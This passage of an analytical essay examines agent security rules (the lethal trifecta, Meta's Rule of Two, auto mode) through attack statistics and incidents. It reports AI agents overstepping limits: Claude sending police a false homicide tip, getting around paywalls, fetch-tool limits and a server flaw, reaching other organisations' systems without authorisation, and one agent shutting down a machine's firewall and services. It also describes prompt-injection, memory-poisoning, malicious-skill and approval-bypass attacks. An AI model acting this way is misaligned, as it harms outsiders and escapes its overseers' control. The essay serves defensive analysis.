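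Tests from late 2026 show that newer models resist fixed attacks well and revised ones much less well. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave seven agents 1,024 tasks that contained planted instructions. The original instructions succeeded on between 0.49% and 4% of tasks. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the attack as they went:

| Model | First attempt | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, where the attack had to change something |
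|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The first column predicts the second poorly. Fixed attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 than against Sonnet 5, but revised attacks succeeded about twice as often. If the success rate against GPT-5.5 had stayed at 0.49% per attempt, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded on about 27% of tasks, rather than the observed 65%.

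The last column is closer to the harms that the Rule of Two addresses, because the other attacks only altered the agent's answer. Sonnet 5 did fairly well there. These figures measure the agents' own resistance, and a reviewer such as auto mode might have blocked some of the harmful actions.

Attackers can also choose a goal that resembles the user's own. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models against such attacks. On one set of tasks, attacks with a harmful goal succeeded 1.4% of the time in one try and 2.8% within three against Opus 5, and 2.1% and 5.7% against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the goal was only to produce a wrong result, the success rates within three tries were higher, at 7.5% against Opus 5 and 32.4% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Any reviewer, human or model, is likely to find such attacks hard to spot because the action looks like part of the job.

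*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (November 2026) reports a more favourable result. Claude Opus 5.5 completed all 288 of its runs in Claude Code without an unauthorised action. The researchers had written the attacks in advance, and the runs used only 24 different tasks. By the same calculation as before, the result rules out attack success rates above about 1% if all the runs were independent, or about 12% if only the tasks were. The researchers say they couldn't measure how well their safeguard worked, because the model never attempted anything for it to stop. Anthropic's test of auto mode had nearly the same problem.

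All these percentages depend on accurate scoring, which is difficult. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) audited a benchmark that could report a 21.7% attack success rate when the true figure was 1.2%. The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a certain tool, whatever the agent did with it. Another fault removed 91% of the planted texts before the agent saw them, but the benchmark still counted each one as an attack, which would make an agent look safer than it is. After correction, one model's reported attack success rate fell from 62.8% to zero.

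The US standards agency NIST has also concluded that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive. Until outsiders have spent months trying to defeat auto mode with adaptive attacks, its record against fixed attacks is weak evidence that it can withstand a determined attacker.

### An attack on auto mode

Willison replied to Anthropic's announcement the day after it appeared. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation. He wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about his earlier prediction of a disaster involving coding agents in 2026, comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

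Willison was particularly worried about malicious software packages. Programmers install packages by strangers all the time, and a project's instructions may include one that steals data when it runs. The installation would look routine to the classifier, and he couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent the theft.

Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) described an attack by Johann Rehberger, who had earlier reported the weakness in Claude's upload route. Rehberger got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute harmful code hidden in material it had downloaded. He says the attack worked up to 80% of the time, though over a small number of runs. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command.

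A reader of Willison's blog pointed out that this wasn't strictly a prompt injection, because Claude ran a program without identifying what the program would load and never followed an instruction from the attacker. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the result of 0 in 720, but it does undermine the claim that auto mode defeats the trifecta. The agent still had private data, a stranger's files and a network connection, and the theft of data harms the user whichever kind of attack is used.

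Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

### How low a failure rate has to be

A success rate of 1% sounds small, but an attacker can try more than once. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
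|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The 4% and 0.4% rows correspond to the two limits from the Trajectory Labs test. The attempts don't have to reach the same person, because an attacker who doesn't care which company's passwords they steal can send one email to each of 1,000 companies.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the table is only a rough guide. Sending the same failed message again may achieve little, and a company may notice the attack and block the sender. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do much better than the table suggests, as the results for GPT-5.5 show.

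The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI companies should accept some unreliability and plan for it as Victorian engineers did. Those engineers couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron, so they built bridges stronger than necessary and included spare supports. Programmers, by contrast, are used to faults that disappear once fixed, so they tend to hope that more training data or a better system prompt will eliminate prompt injection.

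Willison mostly agreed with this as a way to build software on unreliable models, but not as a way to secure it. "In application security, 99% is a failing grade," he wrote, because an attacker, unlike a random fault, will look for the remaining 1%.

Each argument is right about a different danger. Mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder are like the faulty iron. They happen at some rate, and halving the rate halves the damage. Auto mode suits that problem well, and Anthropic says it tuned the classifier mainly for Claude's own mistakes and excesses. An attacker, however, can keep trying, so halving the success rate may only mean they have to send twice as many emails.

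A second safeguard also helps less if it tends to fail in the same cases as the first. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed, so the missed commands seem to have been harder for people too. A person who checked everything auto mode allowed would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

A fixed limit in software adds more protection because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. If Ruth's mail service allowed Marvin to write only to people she had written to before, a message that deceived both Marvin and its reviewer still couldn't get Marvin to send her mail directly to a stranger. Ruth could approve new addresses herself. She might see a few prompts a week, each showing the recipient and the full text, and have some reason to read them. As with Meta's Email-Bot, an attacker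 could still get the agent to send harmful messages to existing contacts, so the automatic reviewer would still be useful.

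## Harms the rules miss and work they rule out

An agent can satisfy both rules and still do harm, and many of the agents people most want can't satisfy either rule without supervision. Better enforcement wouldn't solve these problems, because both come from where the rules set their limits.

Meta's Rule of Two closed much of the largest gap in the trifecta by covering changes of state as well as data theft. Willison soon noticed a gap in Meta's rule too.

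### The dispute over [AC]

The Rule of Two misses some harms from agents that combine [A] and [C], a pair that Meta's diagram originally called "safe". In an update to his post of 2 November 2025, Willison objected that such an agent can cause harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair would undermine the simplicity of telling people to choose two.

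Meta softened the label, and Mick Ayzenberg replied for the company that an agent without [B] can't reach any system that matters to its user's security. One of the people behind the rule said on Hacker News that the rule sets a minimum standard and doesn't cover everything a secure agent needs.

Ayzenberg's reading protects only the agent's user. If Ruth used Meta's research browser, a hostile page could get it to post abuse on a public forum or send false bookings to a charity. Her data would stay private and her accounts would be unharmed, so the agent would satisfy both rules while harming the forum and the charity.

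### Harm without an attacker

An agent of this kind misused a form without any attacker's help. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it might have information about one of them.

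Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe anyone. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, destructive submissions and the entry of personal details, but they didn't stop the model from filling in and sending ordinary forms. The site marked the tip as spam and didn't forward it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

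This agent read strangers' pages and could submit forms, but nothing in the published account suggests that it had access to private data or a sensitive system. It was therefore an [AC] agent, and either rule would have let it run unsupervised. The false tip could have wasted detectives' time and distressed the victim's family, though it posed no danger to Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead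 of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

An agent that keeps trying to get around obstacles weakens the Rule of Two, because the developer counts only the properties that the agent's tools provide. If the agent gets into a server or past a paywall, it gains access that nobody counted and may move from [AC] to [ABC] by itself. If it gets around the limits of its fetch tool, it may also reopen an outbound channel that the developer thought was closed.

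The developer's own count can be wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. This search missed the fourth case because it left out some other transcripts in which Claude had access.

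These cases were rare. Anthropic later screened about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But the cases show that even an AI company can be mistaken about whether its agent has an outbound channel, so a label marking the channel as closed needs a test to confirm it.

Agents can also do damage in the [BC] configuration, where everything they read is trustworthy. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent for a basic security check of a computer. The agent changed the firewall and stopped services until nobody could reach the machine. Each step seemed to justify the next, which Deng and colleagues call intent drift. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often agents drift this far.

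Removing [C] would have prevented both that outage and the police tip, because an agent that can't change or send anything can make mistakes only in its answers. Keeping out untrusted content wouldn't have prevented the outage, and withholding private data wouldn't have prevented the tip. In a step close to removing [C], Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny.

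Meta never promised protection from mistakes, as its full post makes clear. But a company that remembers only "choose two" could approve an agent like the one that wrote to the Philadelphia police.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Meta's rule limits the properties an agent may combine within a session, so it works best if each session starts without information from earlier ones. Many personal agents keep information between sessions because people want an assistant that remembers them.

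OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory in plain text files, which it loads into the context window every time it starts. One file stores what the agent has learned, and another sets out its personality and guidelines.

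An attacker who gets text into either file can influence every later session. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy in the agent's memory, and in later sessions the agent cited the policy and refused a harmless request. That refusal does little damage, but a planted instruction to leak data could persist in the same way. Li and colleagues add that such an instruction may have no effect until a later event triggers it.

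Suppose Ruth runs Marvin in two configurations. On Monday it researches walks on the open web without access to her accounts, which makes it [AC]. On Tuesday it answers mail from club members she trusts, which makes it [BC]. Each session seems to have only two of the three properties. But if the sessions share memory, a sentence from a web page Marvin read on Monday can reach Tuesday's session, which has private data and can send mail.

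The Rule of Two catches this only if Ruth counts the memory as an untrustworthy input. Tuesday's session then has all three properties, and so will every later session that combines [B] and [C], until someone cleans the memory. In effect, any agent that reads the web and remembers what it read has [A] permanently, so it may have [B] or [C] but not both.

Ruth could avoid this by giving each configuration its own memory. Marvin would then be less useful, since it might learn on Monday that a path had flooded and not know it on Tuesday when a member asked about the walk. Ruth could also approve each note before Marvin carried it between configurations, which would be practical if there were only a few.

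A programmer who commented on Willison's post went further, arguing that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could themselves be an untrusted input because nobody knows everything in the training data. On that view, every agent has [A] from the start. Deng and colleagues exclude this danger by assuming that the weights are trustworthy, and both rules make much the same assumption. That is reasonable for rules about prompt injection, but a model with a hidden fault could misuse a [BC] agent's access even if it had read nothing hostile.

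### Attacks that bypass the model

Some attacks on agents don't need the model to follow any instruction. OpenClaw users can add other people's skills, which may include code, from a public marketplace. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill there. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among the first 2,857 it checked, or about 12%. Later reports put the total at 1,184.

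One of these skills looked like a weather assistant but stole the user's access keys. Someone applying either rule would probably have counted it only as a source of untrusted content, based on its stated purpose. But code that runs on the user's computer can do anything the user's account can. The remedy is to check the code or run it in a sandbox.

OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws, one of which let a malicious web page take control of the agent through the user's browser. An owner who had chosen the agent's properties carefully could still have lost control of it, because the attack went through the program around the model, and only a software update fixes a flaw of that kind.

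These cases are a reason not to treat the rules as a complete security review, which Meta also warns against, but they don't undermine the rules as advice about prompt injection.

### What a yes-or-no answer hides

Both rules can give the same answer for agents that could do very different amounts of damage. An agent that answers a walking club's enquiries may have all three properties, and so may one that runs the payroll for 4,000 people. A [BC] agent that can delete a company's production data passes, even though a single mistake might do more damage than the club's agent ever could.

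Dane Stuckey of OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that asking the Atlas browser's agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than telling it to review your emails and take whatever actions are needed. The agent could have all three properties in both cases, since a logged-in shop also holds private details and displays text written by strangers. But the shopping request is narrower, so an attacker has less to exploit and the user can more easily see that something has gone wrong.

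In the Hacker News discussion of Willison's post, one security practitioner called the Rule of Two inadequate even as a rule of thumb. The commenter objected mainly to the word "safe", which Meta has since removed, but also worried that one sentence that managers like to hear can derail a company's whole approach to security, especially if it promises to save money.

Meta's own caveats support part of this criticism. Meta says that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, and that developers need several layers of defence rather than the rule alone. However, people repeat a short rule much more often than they repeat its caveats.

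Willison also worries about false assurance. When Stuckey described OpenAI's overlapping safeguards for Atlas, Willison replied that "defense in depth" can create a false sense of security if every layer is merely hard to get past, because a determined attacker may get through all of them. The practitioner's concern is that a simple rule leaves out so much, and both can be right. A company needs at least one limit that doesn't depend on the model, and it also needs to know which harms that limit doesn't cover.

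Another commenter argued that strict yes-or-no properties would make most autonomous work impossible, and proposed replacing them with scores for how sensitive the data is and how far to trust each input. The titles of open browser tabs, for example, would get the lowest trust score, because any website can set its own title. Cutting each title to the part the user can see might raise the score enough for an agent that handles only mildly sensitive data to read it.

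A trust score is hard to set, however. It amounts to an estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, and tests with revised attacks show that this can rise from under 1% to well over half as the attacker keeps trying. Developers can be more confident about the possible damage, because ordinary software can cap it. If a support agent can refund at most £20 at a time and £200 a day, then an attacker who controls it completely for a week can take no more than

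7 × £200 = £1,400

The company can decide whether the agent's work is worth that risk. This calculation needs no estimate of how well the model resists injections.

Caps don't protect secrets, because a single leaked password or medical record may do lasting harm. A graded rule could therefore allow more freedom with small payments and reversible changes than with private data.

### Why people want all three properties

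The agents that the rules restrict most are often the ones people find most useful. An email assistant gets private data and untrusted content from the same inbox and has to send replies. A coding agent works on a company's private code, reads documentation and libraries written by strangers, and needs a network connection to install packages. An always-on personal agent does both jobs and can use whatever else its owner connects. Even the ordinary Claude chat had all three properties when Ayush Paul attacked it.

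Rob Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, argues that the problem is greatest for agents meant to replace a worker. He gives three examples, with a safer version of each:

| Agent | What it reads | What it does unsupervised | Bowley's safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance assistant | Invoices and suppliers' websites | Pays the invoices | Drafts payments for a person to approve |
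| Customer support agent | Customers' emails and an online system | Issues refunds | Suggests refunds |
| Server maintenance agent | Logs and web pages about known faults | Changes live settings | Works only in a sandbox |

All three unsupervised versions combine private data, untrusted content and the power to act. Each safer version gives up the autonomy that made the idea attractive. Bowley concludes that it doesn't seem possible to build fully autonomous agents safely without a way to contain the trifecta, and that there may never be one.

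His examples support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. They also leave out a middle course, letting software check the action. A finance department's software can compare each invoice with the original order and the delivery record, and confirm that the supplier's bank details haven't changed. The agent could then pay matching invoices by itself and send the rest to a person. An attacker who controlled the agent could at most get it to pay a genuine bill. This check works because companies already keep the records it needs, but nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a reply to a customer is appropriate.

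Meta acknowledges that some "highly sought-after" uses, such as background tasks, will be hard to fit within the rule. Meta's own Muse is an agent of that kind.

OpenClaw shows how strong the demand is. According to Li and colleagues, it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use as bookmarks, within four days of taking its present name in late January 2026. By 3 March it had more than 250,000, passing React, a popular tool for building websites that had collected about 243,000 in ten years. By late April it had over 3 million monthly users and more than 40,000 skills.

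Li and colleagues trace this growth partly to the design choices that make OpenClaw dangerous. People without programming skills could install it, and it could do almost anything on their computers. It had all three properties from the start. A Microsoft assessment they cite found that most users set it to approve actions automatically. Li and colleagues also compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own device and had security strong enough for large companies.

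The numbers show that many people want such an agent, but not whether those people had weighed the risk. Starring a project takes almost no effort, and many users will not have known how much of their computer the agent could expose.

### The price of the third property

Defenders of the Rule of Two can answer that it doesn't forbid any of these products, because it lets an agent have all three properties if it is supervised. Meta presents the choice as a trade-off between designs that require more effort from the user and designs that limit what the agent can do. The developer decides whether the third property is worth the supervision.

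How high the price is depends on the job. If a person needs *h* minutes to do something and *r* minutes to review the agent's attempt, then supervision preserves this share of the time saved:

1 − *r*/*h*

If an invoice takes ten minutes to process by hand and one minute to check, a finance department can have a person approve every payment and still save 90% of the time. If an email reply takes two minutes to write and 30 seconds to check, the user saves 75%. But opening a file takes a few seconds, about as long as approving an agent's request to open it, so the user saves nothing. These times are only illustrations, but they show why supervision suits agents that prepare a few substantial actions and annoys people whose agents take hundreds of small steps.

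The formula works only if the reviewer reads the draft, and people who face too many prompts stop reading. A commenter on Willison's post predicted that they would "rubber stamp everything", which would restore the third property while appearing to remove it. Someone replied that a person who mainly checks work can still get through much more of it. Another suggested, cynically, that companies need a human in the loop so that they have an employee to fire when something goes wrong.

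Willison says he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. An agent faces no such consequences. Making an employee responsible for hundreds of approvals a day gives a company someone to blame without making the agent safer.

The approval software also has to work. Li and colleagues describe four flaws that let commands get past OpenClaw's approval system. In all four, the software displayed a command in one form and ran it in another, so a careful user could have approved one action and authorised a different one. These flaws can be fixed, but until they are, its approval prompt isn't the "reliable means of validation" that Meta's exception requires.

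The defenders' answer works best for companies, which can afford to build checks and will bear the losses from their own mistakes. It works less well for someone who installs a free AI agent at home and turns off the prompts, because that agent then has all three properties and its user hasn't built any checks. Some of the harm may fall on other people, such as friends whose messages are on the computer.

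### A wider rule or a looser one

Critics who cite the [AC] dispute, agents' mistakes and memory want a wider rule, while those who cite Bowley's jobs and OpenClaw's popularity want a looser one. The objection about degrees is a reason to do both, tightening the limits on an agent that can delete production data and relaxing them for one that can only make small refunds.

It is hard to satisfy both groups by changing the list of forbidden combinations. Meta's rule lets seven of the eight possible combinations of [A], [B] and [C] run unsupervised. If it also required supervision for [AC], to protect outsiders from hijacked agents, six would remain. To guard against mistakes as well, it would have to require supervision for every agent with [C], and only four would remain: [A], [B], [AB] and agents with none of the three properties. None of these can send or change anything. Marvin could read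 Ruth's mail and advise her, but she would have to approve anything it sent or changed.

Many people would ignore a rule that strict. Most OpenClaw users already approve actions automatically, and a rule that required more approvals would give other people a reason to do the same. But if a looser rule let developers grant all three properties to any agent whose model had a good test record, they would again be relying on the model to resist attacks, which both rules are meant to avoid.

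Meta's rule would work better as a minimum, combined with a separate limit on how much harm any single action can do. The software could hold forms addressed to strangers until a person approves them, which would have caught the police tip even though the agent was only [AC]. The software could also let an agent with all three properties make small refunds without approval, as long as the agent could see only the current customer's records. The customer could then extract little beyond their own details and a capped sum of money. An agent that can read a whole mailbox and write to anyone would still need supervision, because a spending cap doesn't limit the damage from a leaked secret.
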